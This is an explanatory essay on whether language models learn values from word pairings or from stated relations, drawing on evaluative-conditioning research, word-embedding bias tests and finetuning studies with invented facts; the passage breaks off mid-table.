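# Associative and propositional learning of values in language models

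## What does it mean to learn a value from a pairing or from a claim?

People come to like or dislike many things without ever sitting down to judge them: a brand that keeps turning up beside happy faces, a politician whose picture keeps turning up beside bad news. Psychologists disagree about why. Some hold that the pairing leaves a mental link between the two things, others that people form a belief about how the two relate. The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the text they learn from constantly sets companies, people and actions beside praise, blame, harm and benefit. An invented company called Orvane makes the difference easy to see. Imagine a learner who has never heard of Orvane and who reads one of these sentences:

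- Orvane causes fraud.
- Orvane prevents fraud.

The sentences "Orvane causes fraud" and "Orvane prevents fraud" both put "Orvane" one word away from "fraud". A learner of pairings, which stores only which things occur together, learns from either sentence that Orvane is somewhat bad, because Orvane goes with fraud and fraud is bad. A learner of claims concludes from "causes" that Orvane does harm and from "prevents" that it does good. More reading makes the disagreement worse. After a thousand articles about Orvane's work protecting people from fraud, the learner of pairings has a very low opinion of the company.

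The two learners also respond differently to a denial. "It is false that Orvane causes fraud" pairs Orvane with fraud once more, so the learner of pairings lowers its rating of Orvane again. The learner of claims rejects the accusation and keeps roughly the same rating, though it may lower it slightly because someone needed to deny the accusation.

### The psychologists' vocabulary

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing, caused by pairing it with something they already like or dislike. The first thing, which is initially neutral, is called the conditioned stimulus (CS), and the second is called the unconditioned stimulus (US). Valence is how good or bad someone considers a thing. In the sentences above, Orvane is the CS and fraud is a US with negative valence. *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning* (De Houwer, 2007) gives the example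 of Coca-Cola's "have a Coke and a smile" advertisements, in which the brand name is the CS and the smiling people are the US.

De Houwer's main complaint was that psychologists used "evaluative conditioning" for what the advertiser does, for the resulting change in liking, and for the theory that this change comes from an association formed automatically in the viewer's memory. He proposed keeping the term for the change in liking, which leaves its cause open. Even researchers who believe in automatic associations accept this. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, argue that people learn both associatively and propositionally, and state that a change in liking after pairings does not show which kind of learning produced it.

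Establishing the effect takes care because repetition alone can change how much people like something. An experimenter has to compare a CS that appeared with good things against an equivalent CS that appeared equally often with bad things, or compare people who saw the pairings with people who saw the same items apart. Such comparisons are mostly unavailable outside the laboratory. De Houwer gives the example of a person who dislikes spiders, which may be because of bad experiences or because of genes. It is similarly hard to tell why a language model describes a real company negatively, since nobody can easily retrain it without the bad news about that company. Using invented names like Orvane avoids this problem.

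An association is a link between two representations. De Houwer (2018), in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning*, describes it as a structure that lets activation spread from one node to another. For example, the thought of Orvane activates the thought of fraud and the bad feeling that comes with it. Unlike a proposition, the link doesn't specify how Orvane and fraud are related, and it can't be true or false. A proposition can be true or false even if nobody can check it, as with "angels have wings". In an example from Gawronski and Bodenhausen, a person may have a bare link between aspirin and headaches, which makes their evaluation of aspirin more negative, and also believe that aspirin reduces headaches, which makes it more positive. A person may also deny that smoking causes cancer and still have the link between smoking and cancer.

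A relational qualifier is information about how the CS and the US relate, such as "causes", "prevents", "is the enemy of" or "it is false that". It doesn't have to be in the same sentence as the pairing. De Houwer mentions a procedure in which everyone sees the same pairs of made-up and real words on a screen, but some people are told beforehand that the words in each pair are synonyms and others that they are antonyms.

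An evaluation that follows the pairing may not come from an association. "Orvane keeps coming up in connection with fraud" is itself a proposition, and a sensible reader might infer from it that Orvane is probably crooked. *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer, 2018) suggests that people do something like this by default, reading a pairing as a sign that the two things are similar. The informative cases are therefore those where the text states a relation that blocks the inference, as "prevents" does.

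### Asking for an evaluation and inferring one

In a direct measure, a person or model reports the evaluation, for example by rating how much they like something from −5 to +5. In an indirect measure, researchers infer the evaluation from something else, such as speed, errors, word probabilities or behaviour. The best-known indirect measure for people is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which participants sort words with two keys. The CS shares a key with good words in one block and with bad words in another. Participants who sort faster when the CS shares a key with good words get a score in the CS's favour.

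Hughes and colleagues used both kinds of measure in one experiment. Participants saw four unfamiliar words (Morag, Cacht, Ailbe and Struan) over 48 trials, some with pleasant pictures such as a dog or a lake, others with unpleasant ones such as a war scene or a garbage dump. On each trial the word and the picture ended up either close together or far apart. In the ratings of the 112 people whose data the researchers kept, the preference for the words shown with pleasant pictures averaged 5.93 when word and picture had ended up close together and 3.16 when they had ended up apart. On the IAT the corresponding scores were 0.11 and 0.08, with no reliable difference between them. Distance mattered a good deal on one measure and not detectably on the other. (The instructions had told participants to watch which items moved together, which may have fed into the ratings.)

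Assuming that the ratings capture beliefs and the IAT captures associations is one of the errors Sherman and Klein (2021) describe in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*. They point out that indirect measures share only the method of inferring an evaluation from performance on a task, and that several processes contribute to any such performance. In the Stroop task, for example, a person names the ink colour of a printed colour word. An adult who overcomes the habit of reading the word does as well as a small child who cannot read and so has no such habit, which shows that different processes can produce the same score.

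### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Orvane prevents fraud" might come out as "Or", "vane", "prevents" and "fraud". At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess about what comes next. Training compares the guess with the token that actually follows and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "fraud" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. The training procedure then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it computes, so that the penalty on that text would be slightly smaller next time. That is next-token prediction. (How much it can teach beyond which words occur together is a separate question, and a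 contested one.)

Pretraining is the first and longest round of this training, on trillions of tokens of general text. Finetuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of a polite assistant answering questions or, in an experiment, a few thousand articles about Orvane. Developers also train models by rewarding good answers, but learning from text that someone else wrote matters most here.

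A model can also receive text in context, meaning that someone includes it in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights. If a user pastes in an article about Orvane and asks for an opinion, the model can use the word "prevents" while it composes the answer, but it keeps nothing from the article after the conversation ends. After finetuning on the same article, the model no longer has the text, so anything it retains about Orvane must be in the changed weights. Judging Orvane correctly with the article in the prompt therefore shows that the model can understand the claim when it is present, but finetuning on the article might still teach it only an association between Orvane and the thing it prevents.

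### Three things that people call a model's values

The most basic thing a model can learn about values is what people approve of. A model can report that nearly everyone condemns fraud, and it can use the same knowledge to write a convincing speech for a villain who loves fraud. A model can also learn to express evaluations, either directly, when a user asks what it thinks of Orvane, or indirectly, through its choice of words. Finally, what it learns can affect how it chooses when it acts. For example, when hiring an auditor for a client, it might pass over Orvane for a rival that charges the same.

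*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's stated attitudes correlate modestly with their behaviour. One review found that the correlation was rarely above 0.30, and another put the average at 0.38. Psychologists hoped the Implicit Association Test (IAT) would predict behaviour better, but two meta-analyses put its average correlation with behaviour at 0.27 and 0.14. Meissner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because liking something is different from wanting it, and wanting may often be what drives behaviour.

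*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, the pattern in its decisions when the prompt describes a concrete situation. The two differ, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared question formats. Letting models declare themselves neutral between two abstract values removed weak preferences from their stated rankings, which then agreed much better with their forced choices in scenarios. When models could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the scenarios, many consistently did, and the agreement fell to around zero or below. Reminding a model of its stated ranking did not reliably bring its choices into line. Some of the reported gap probably comes from forcing an answer where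 the model has no firm preference. Choices in written scenarios are also only a proxy for action, though a closer one than stated opinions.

Indirect measures of bias in models are also hard to interpret. A model may reject the premise of the question "Are men better at leadership?", as *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes, and still show the stereotype in a word-association task. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a test by Bai and colleagues that gives a model two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words to associate with them, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most current models that passed explicit tests of bias still sorted the words along stereotyped lines. The models may have a bias that their finetuning covers up, or they may have responded to the request for associations as one for knowledge of how people talk. The same paper describes a follow-up in which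 ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations, which fits the second explanation. Implicit bias in people is open to a similar question. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the view that it reflects statistical regularities in the environment more than deep-seated individual prejudice.

### Which text carries values, and the question to ask of it

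Value-laden text includes open praise and blame, moral argument, stories with good and bad characters, and reports of harm and benefit. The reports can convey a value without evaluative words. For example, few readers of "Orvane's software got 4,000 pensioners their savings back" would doubt that Orvane is good, even though the sentence doesn't evaluate it.

In most such text, the pairing and the claim support the same value. The text mentions murderers alongside murders and also says that they commit them, so both kinds of learner end up with a negative value for murderers, and asking about murderers can't distinguish the two. The pairing and the claim support different values when a person or thing has the role of dealing with something bad. Text mentions firefighters alongside burning houses, oncologists alongside tumours, and human rights lawyers alongside torture, so a learner that used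 only pairings would give all of them a negative value.

After training on text that names a CS together with a US and states a relation between them, does the model's evaluation of the CS follow the valence of the US, the stated relation, or some mixture of the two? Béna, Mauclet and Corneille (2022) asked much the same question about people in *Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning?* The co-occurrence effect is the part of an evaluation that follows the valence of the US regardless of the stated relation, and the relational effect is the part that follows the stated relation.

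With Orvane a simple calculation pulls them apart. Train one copy of a model on "causes" and another on "prevents", and score each copy's evaluation of Orvane from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), with 0 as the score before training. The average of the two scores estimates the co-occurrence effect, and half the difference between them estimates the relational effect. The numbers below are made up:

| Learner | After "causes fraud" | After "prevents fraud" | Co-occurrence effect | Relational effect |
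|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of pairings | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Of claims | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Of both | −1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Looking only at the "prevents" copy could be misleading because, as Gawronski and Bodenhausen point out, the two influences can cancel each other out. A score near zero might mean that the model learned nothing about Orvane, or that it learned a good claim and a bad link of about equal strength.

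A learner that acquired only claims and no associations could also produce the scores in the bottom row, if it thought that causing fraud is terrible and preventing it is merely decent. A negative average is therefore a reason to suspect that the pairing had an effect of its own, but further experiments are needed to find out whether it did.

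## How do psychologists explain attitudes that form when things appear together?

Suppose people read "Orvane prevents fraud" fifty times. Afterwards they say they approve of Orvane, but on the Implicit Association Test they are slow to sort its name with good words. Psychologists could explain this in at least three ways. The fifty pairings may have left a link between Orvane and fraud, which the readers overrule when asked for their opinion. Or the readers may believe both that Orvane prevents fraud and that its name often appears near the word "fraud", and under time pressure they may think only of the second belief. Or they may form a new judgment of Orvane each time from the sentences they remember, and remember less of each sentence when they have to hurry.

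### Links and beliefs in one network

In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's associative-propositional evaluation (APE) model, people can learn from one pairing in two ways at once. Seeing Orvane and fraud together activates the representations of both, and representations that are active together become linked, an old idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb. The reader may also form a proposition, such as "Orvane prevents fraud", if the text states that relation and the reader believes it, but the link forms whether or not the reader forms the proposition.

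In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's APE model, the mind holds both links and beliefs in a single layered network. They reject the interpretation, sometimes given to the model, that each has its own store. For example, "Orvane" and "fraud" sit in a lower layer, and the concept "prevents" in a higher layer specifies how they relate. Gawronski and Bodenhausen also claim that a direct link between Orvane and fraud forms in the lower layer, whatever the higher layer contains, but this is disputed.

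De Houwer would count a network that can represent true and false statements as a propositional model, but in 2018 he thought that no associative network came close to reproducing how people use relational information. That doubt is harder to defend now, because large language models are also networks of weighted connections, and they easily handle the difference between "causes" and "prevents" when the sentence is in the prompt. Since a network can be a propositional model in De Houwer's sense, the fact that a language model is a neural network does not settle how it learns values.

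The link can lead either to the US itself or to the feeling the US causes. If Orvane always appears with fraud, the link runs from Orvane to fraud, which psychologists call stimulus-stimulus (S-S) learning. If Orvane appears with fraud one day, arson the next and food poisoning after that, only the reader's bad feeling stays the same, so the link runs from Orvane to that feeling. This is stimulus-response (S-R) learning. The difference matters when the valence of the US changes. For example, people might see a stranger who always appears beside a gangster, then learn that the gangster is an undercover police officer. If the link is S-S, they should now like the stranger more, because the stranger makes them think of someone they admire. If the link is S-R, they should still dislike the stranger.

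When someone later meets the name Orvane, the link produces a spontaneous negative reaction. People accept such a reaction as a basis for judgement and say they dislike Orvane, unless it clashes with something else they have in mind. A reader who recalls that Orvane prevents fraud notices the clash, rejects the reaction and gives a favourable opinion. The link itself doesn't change, so Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect the negative reaction to persist on indirect measures, which they think capture spontaneous reactions.

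Beliefs can change spontaneous reactions too, but in the APE model this depends on whether a person denies a claim or affirms one. Gawronski and Bodenhausen use the stereotype that old people are bad drivers as an example. Only thinking "that's false" activates the link between old people and bad driving again and may strengthen it. If the person instead thinks "old people are good drivers", this creates or activates a link to good driving, which should improve both the spontaneous reaction and the stated opinion.

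A process can be called automatic because it runs without awareness, without intention, with little mental effort, or despite attempts to stop it. Gawronski and Bodenhausen originally held that link formation is automatic in all four senses, although people must pay attention to both items. In their model, forming a proposition requires awareness, and working out a complicated relation takes effort, but people can notice a relation without intending to.

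The claim about awareness is poorly supported. Gawronski and Bodenhausen concede that there is no compelling evidence of a change in liking when experimenters prevent people from noticing the pairing. They conclude that links may form only when people notice the pairing, which keeps links in the theory but makes their formation less automatic. The claim about effort is harder to judge because the samples are small. Mierop, Hütter and Corneille gave people a demanding second task during the pairings in three studies, with 34, 41 and 61 participants. No single study showed that the pairings still changed liking, but an analysis of all 136 participants together did.

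### Liking as a conclusion

Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argued against any separate mechanism that forms links automatically. On their account, people learn from pairings by reasoning about them, with help from unconscious processes of perception and memory retrieval. De Houwer's Integrated Propositional Model works this out for liking. His example is a photograph of a stranger that repeatedly appears with a picture of a beautiful landscape:

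1. The viewer notices the pairing and forms a proposition in working memory, that the stranger and the landscape occur together.
2. The viewer combines this with an older belief, that things which occur together tend to have other things in common, including their valence.
3. The viewer infers that the stranger is good, and stores that conclusion.
4. On seeing the stranger again, the viewer retrieves "this person is good" and feels some liking, without repeating the reasoning.

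In this model, liking depends only on propositions about how good or bad the stranger is. Believing that the stranger appears with something pleasant has no effect on liking until the viewer infers from it how good or bad the stranger is.

De Houwer compares forming a new proposition about a pairing to solving a problem. It normally takes awareness, time, effort and a wish to learn, and people can use whatever information they have, including instructions and what they see happen to others. The later steps can be much quicker. People who are short of time make fast and careless inferences, and retrieving a stored conclusion may take no effort or intention. Someone who decided years ago that Orvane was crooked may now distrust it instantly without knowing why. So a fast or unwanted reaction on an indirect measure is not enough to show an associative link.

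One pairing can also support several beliefs. A reader of the news might believe at once that Orvane and fraud sometimes co-occur, that a mention of Orvane predicts a mention of fraud, and that Orvane causes fraud. Only the last belief makes Orvane responsible for the fraud, so the beliefs have different implications for how much the reader likes Orvane. De Houwer describes a study by Hughes, Ye and others in which the valence of an event affected people's liking of an item more when they learned that the item caused the event than when they learned that it merely predicted it.

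He also suspects that liking generally depends more on believing that two things occur together than on believing that one predicts the other. Sweating before an electric shock prepares a person for it, but liking something isn't preparation for anything. This could explain why dislike tends to persist when the CS later appears many times on its own. The reader stops believing that Orvane predicts fraud, but it is still true that the two used to appear together.

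De Houwer can therefore explain a mixed evaluation of Orvane without any links, as a combination of a favourable belief about what it does and an unfavourable one inferred from what it appears with. He suggests testing this by undermining the assumption that things that appear together are alike. Once people learn that things shown together in this setting are usually opposites, a co-occurrence effect should shrink or reverse if it comes from inference, but persist if it comes from a link alone.

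### Evaluations built from remembered episodes

An evaluation could also be a judgement that people assemble from memory when they need one. Stahl and Aust (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning as Memory-Based Judgment*, take this view and base it on MINERVA 2, a mathematical model of memory that Douglas Hintzman developed in the 1980s. In MINERVA 2 every episode leaves its own trace, which is a list of features of what happened. When the CS appears again, it activates every trace at once, each in proportion to the cube of the trace's similarity to the CS. The sum of the activated traces is what comes to mind. For valence, this amounts to:

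remembered valence = sum over all traces of (similarity)³ × (valence of the episode)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone has read eight bad news stories about Orvane, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the bare name and a valence of −1. Each story contributes −0.125, so together they contribute −1. A hundred cheerful stories about other things, each with a similarity of 0.1, contribute only 0.001 each, or 0.1 in all. The total is −0.9. About seven good stories about Orvane would bring it close to zero, even though all the bad ones would still be in memory.

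Stories that mention Orvane without anything good or bad have a valence of zero, so in this simple version they add nothing and the dislike remains. Psychologists have taken a similar pattern in people as a sign of two kinds of learning. When the CS appears alone after a series of pairings, people stop expecting the US but go on liking or disliking the CS. Aust, Haaf and Stahl (2019), in *A Memory-Based Judgment Account of Expectancy-Liking Dissociations in Evaluative Conditioning*, explain this difference by proposing that people use their memory of the most recent trials to judge whether the US is about to appear, but sum up most of what they have seen to judge how much they like the CS.

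De Houwer regards models like MINERVA 2 as compatible with his own, because a memory of an episode can include how the things in it were related. However, Stahl and Aust set out to explain only effects that involve no reasoning. A memory trace of "Orvane prevents fraud" may well include the word "prevents", but MINERVA 2 adds up valences and so gives the same answer as it would for "Orvane causes fraud". It has no step for working out that preventing a bad thing is good.

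If liking comes from remembered pairings, people who cannot remember how a CS was paired should show little or no effect. Stahl, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects in the absence of feelings of remembering*, looked for exceptions in three experiments and found no support for them. This counts against links that work independently of memory, but less strongly than it may seem, because, as Gawronski and Bodenhausen point out, people may notice a pairing and later forget it, or may guess from their dislike of a CS that it appeared with something bad. In a 2025 conference talk, *Evaluative conditioning for 'remember', 'intuition', and 'guess' pairing memory judgments*, Stahl still described it as a matter of debate whether the effect comes from memory or a separate learning process.

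### What the theories predict

The table compares the theories on four kinds of experiment. In a bare instruction, the experimenter says that a CS will appear with something bad but never shows the pairing. Some entries for the memory-based account are extrapolated from how MINERVA 2 works, because Stahl and Aust leave reasoning out of their account.

| Theory | Relation contradicts the pairing | Bare instruction | Counterconditioning | Revaluation |
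|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE model | Stated opinions follow the relation; spontaneous reactions follow the pairing | Changes opinions, and also spontaneous reactions if the person affirms it | Reverses both | With an S-S link, liking follows the new valence of the US; with an S-R link, it stays the same |
| Integrated Propositional Model | Both follow the relation, except where the belief that the two co-occur also has an influence | Works like pairings that give the same information | Changes liking, as can an instruction announcing it | Liking changes in line with the stated relation if the person reasons again; otherwise it stays the same |
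| Memory-based judgement | No prediction where the answer takes reasoning | Adds a memory of being told | New episodes gradually outweigh old ones | Little change, unless the CS also brings back the news about the US |

Evidence from instructions is less decisive than it seems. Telling people about a pairing can change even their spontaneous reactions. De Houwer expects this because he thinks pairings work by giving people information. Gawronski and Bodenhausen reply that the result shows only that beliefs can change spontaneous reactions, and that mental links might change them too. In their model, the informative test is to give people an instruction that contradicts pairings they have already seen. The instruction should change their opinion but not their spontaneous reaction, whereas seeing the opposite pairings should change both.

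Revaluation can distinguish the theories using only people's stated opinions. If the gangster in the earlier example likes one stranger, Adam, and dislikes another, Ben, people conclude that Adam is bad and Ben is good. They then learn that the gangster was an undercover police officer. If they reason again from the relations, they should now approve of Adam, whom a police officer likes, and disapprove of Ben. If they merely retrieve their old conclusions, they should still disapprove of Adam and approve of Ben. If they rely on S-S links, they should approve of both men, because both remind them of someone they now admire. Gawronski and Bodenhausen consider this last kind of result difficult to explain by beliefs alone.

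### The Perruchet effect

Some of the best evidence for automatic links comes from research on blinking. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Perruchet played people a tone and, on a random half of the trials, followed it with a puff of air to the eye. The participants knew the order was random, but they still expected a puff less after several in a row and more after several tones without one. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Yet the more puffs they had just received, the more often they blinked at the tone.

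A link between the tone and the puff would explain the blinks. In *Dissociating conscious expectancies from automatic-link formation in an electrodermal conditioning paradigm*, Perruchet, Grégoire and colleagues (2015) reason that the link should strengthen over a run of pairings while conscious expectation falls. If people blinked because they expected a puff, the blinks should have fallen too. In *Dissociating the Effects of Automatic Activation and Explicit Expectancy on Reaction Times*, Perruchet, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz (2006) found the same pattern in four experiments on response speed. People responded fastest to a target when they expected it least, after runs that should have made the link strongest. In *Associations or Repetitions?*, Lee Cheong Lem, Moul and colleagues (2018) report that some researchers consider this split between expectation and response the best evidence for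 more than one learning process.

Defenders of the propositional account reply that the tone may have little to do with the pattern. After a run of pairings, the recent puffs could leave the eye more ready to blink at anything. In the response-speed version, a run of pairings is also a run of button presses, and people press faster when they have just made the same movement. Researchers can test this explanation by keeping the run of puffs or targets but breaking its connection with the tone. If the pattern stays just as strong, a link between tone and target isn't needed to explain it.

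The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. Weidemann, McAndrew and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for multiple processes contributing to the Perruchet effect*, attribute the effect to both associative learning and response priming, which is the readiness left by a recent response. Destrebecqz, Vande Velde and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the Perruchet effect*, also argue that the strength of the association plays a role.

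Even if links alone produced the effect, it would mainly challenge the broad claim of Mitchell and colleagues that reasoning underlies all human learning from pairings. It would be much weaker evidence about liking. A blink prepares the eye for a puff, so it makes sense to ask whether people blink because they expect one. Liking Orvane doesn't depend on what someone expects in the next second, and De Houwer's model of liking could still be correct if blinking worked differently. The participants also knew that puffs followed tones, so the effect doesn't show that people learn from pairings they haven't noticed.

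### Could any result refute these theories?

Critics often complain that propositional theories can explain any result. A theorist can say that people believed the stated relation if their evaluation follows it, and that they also believed the two things co-occur if their evaluation follows the pairing despite the relation. De Houwer largely accepts the complaint, and writes that it will remain "difficult if not impossible" to refute models like his. He argues that such a theory can still be useful, because it can organise what psychologists know and lead them to effects they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. He adds that mathematical models are often no easier to refute in practice, since researchers can adjust the parameters.

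This is a reasonable defence of propositional theories as a guide to research, but it makes them weak explanations of existing results, because a belief proposed after seeing the data explains very little. The theory is easier to disprove when its supporters say in advance which belief produces the effect and what would change that belief, as De Houwer does with the assumption that things shown together are alike. If people gave up that assumption and the co-occurrence effect stayed the same size, he could still invent another belief, but that explanation would be much less convincing.

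Critics say much the same about the APE model. It allows beliefs to affect spontaneous reactions and links to affect stated opinions, so it might seem to fit any pattern of results. Gawronski and Bodenhausen answer that the model rules out some patterns, and that a few of these have occurred. In one series of studies, Peters and Gawronski had people read good and bad statements about strangers and told them right after each statement whether it was true. The APE model predicted that spontaneous reactions would follow the proportion of good and bad statements regardless of truth, but the reactions depended on which statements were true. Gawronski and Bodenhausen argue that this wrong prediction shows the model can be falsified.

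That answer works for the prediction but only partly for the theory, because its authors kept the theory and reinterpreted the evidence. They now suggest that a gap between spontaneous reactions and stated opinions may arise when people express an evaluation rather than when they learn it. For example, someone who learns about the pairing and the relation at different times may lack the time to combine them in a fast test. This explanation fits several conflicting results, but they acknowledge that it fits a theory without links just as well. In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, Mitchell and colleagues had already challenged supporters of two learning systems to specify them clearly enough to test.

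Gawronski and Bodenhausen say they would agree that there is no need to assume associative learning if better methods also failed to find direct links that form during learning. The APE model would then be mainly a theory of how people express evaluations they acquired by forming beliefs.

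## Does predicting the next word teach more than which words occur together?

A program that did nothing but count words would learn only pairings. Its basic measure might be pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Suppose someone cuts a collection of news into a million short passages. "Orvane" occurs in 1,000 of them, "fraud" in 2,000, and both words in 200. By chance they would share 2 passages, so they occur together 100 times as often as expected, and their PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. "Tuesday" occurs in 5,000 passages and shares 5 with "Orvane", the number expected by chance, so the PMI of that pair is 0. The PMI of "Orvane" and "fraud" is the same whether all 200 passages have "causes" between the two words or all have "prevents".

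### Words and the company they keep

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and programs such as GloVe apply this idea. They start from counts of which words occur near each other in a large collection of web text, and choose a list of, say, 300 numbers for each word so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. "Tulip" and "daffodil" are therefore close together when the lists are treated as coordinates.

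An embedding can capture some information from the verb, because "prevents" is also one of Orvane's neighbours. A company that often occurs near "prevents" and "protects" may have an embedding close to those of other security firms. But the verb counts only as one more neighbour, and the usual counts ignore word order, so "Orvane prevents fraud" and "fraud prevents Orvane" have the same effect on the embedding.

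Even so, embeddings contain a great deal about what people like. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to them and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test. In place of reaction times it uses the cosine between two words' lists, which is close to 1 when the lists point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. Each word w gets a score:

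s(w) = average cosine of w with pleasant words − average cosine of w with unpleasant words

To compare flowers with insects, the researchers subtract the average score of the insect names from that of the flower names, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores of all the names:

d = [ average s(flowers) − average s(insects) ] / standard deviation of s

The embeddings associated flowers with pleasant words more than they did insects, and European-American names more than African-American ones. They also associated male names more with careers and female names more with family. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan's post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the embeddings reproduced every human result the team tried. The effects may be smaller than measured, since *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) mentions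 a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

One reader commented under Narayanan's post that a rant against the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link in an embedding. The denied accusation against Orvane raises the same problem, and a method that only counts neighbouring words has no good way to avoid it.

Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used similar word representations to predict people's implicit attitudes to thousands of concepts. They take the match as a sign that these attitudes come from the same mechanisms as other judgements that such representations predict. That inference about how people learn seems hasty, because the words that appear near a concept usually agree with what the text claims about it. Counts of neighbouring words would therefore predict people's attitudes fairly well even if people had formed all of them from claims.

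### What the training loss rewards

A language model also begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, but its later layers change the list according to the words that came before. At the end it gives each token v in its vocabulary a score z(v), and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u

The training loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

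L = −(1/T) × sum over t of ln p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

A language model predicts each token from all the preceding tokens in order, so nothing in the loss limits it to learning which words occur together. For example, half the training articles might read "Orvane causes fraud, so the regulator fined it" and the other half "Orvane prevents fraud, so the regulator thanked it". A model that learned only that Orvane occurs with fraud could at best give "fined" and "thanked" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. A model that used the verb could give the right word a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, so training would push the model to use the verb.

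But training pushes a model this way only where the verb helps it predict something. If every article reads "Orvane prevents fraud" and stops there, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by memorising which words follow "Orvane", without connecting prevention to anything good. How much a model learns from real text beyond which words occur together therefore has to be tested empirically.

### From pairings to using the context

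In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking with young children. The transcripts include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the scene notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the data that "book" in the notes was related to "book" in speech.

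They tested this with 100 common nouns. In the matching condition, a note that the child asked for a new book came before the child's words "I love this", and the researchers measured the model's surprisal at the spoken token "book". Surprisal is the same quantity as the training penalty. In the mismatching condition the note mentioned a toy instead. The difference is what the matching note contributes:

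gain = surprisal at "book" after the wrong note − surprisal at "book" after the right note

In transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the gain grew steadily during training. The researchers also checked how well a word's gain could be predicted from how often its two tokens had occurred in the same stretch of 512 training tokens. These predictions improved early in training and then got worse, while the gain kept growing. In LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, the predictions kept improving and the gain stayed small.

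Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers first exploit co-occurrence and later learn something more general. The weakening relation is only moderate evidence for this, since it could also arise if predictions of frequent words had little room left to improve while predictions of rarer words were still improving. Their analysis of the network's internals is more convincing. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, specialised in carrying the noun from the scene note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off after 20,000 training steps raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared when pictures replaced the notes.

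So next-word prediction can teach a model a general way of using information in its prompt. But the right note was always in the prompt, and matching a noun to its counterpart is much simpler than working out what "prevents" implies. A separate question is whether a model that learns a fact in its weights stores a relation or a pairing.

### Invented capitals and their animals

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this with facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital was Copperton, which was famous for its lion. They then finetuned three models (Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Llama 3 with 70 billion, and Gemma with 7 billion) on one of two sets of texts.

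The narrative texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The referencing texts conveyed it indirectly. One listed four cities with a colour for each, including green for Copperton, and ended by stating that the capital city of Andoria is coloured green. Others posed the fact as a multiple-choice question and gave only the letter of the answer. The wrong cities therefore also appeared alongside Andoria, and a model could not complete the text just by producing the city associated with Andoria.

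Zhang and colleagues used two ratios of probabilities to find out what the models had learned:

comparison ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Northbridge" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A high comparison ratio shows that the model connects Andoria with the right city, which either kind of learner would do. The negation ratio distinguishes the two kinds. A learner of pairings predicts "Copperton" because the sentence contains "Andoria" and "capital", and both words are still there when "not" is added. With made-up numbers, it might give "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 after "is" and 0.88 after "is not", a ratio of about 1.02. A learner that had stored the claim would expect a different city after "is not", so its ratio would be well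 above 1.

After the narrative texts, the models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. After the referencing texts, both ratios were clearly above 1. The same pretrained models could therefore use "not" when they had learned the fact from referencing texts, so an inability to handle the word probably doesn't explain the narrative result.

The researchers also asked the models questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the two-step questions, a model had to name the animal that a given country's capital is famous for.

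| Model | Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
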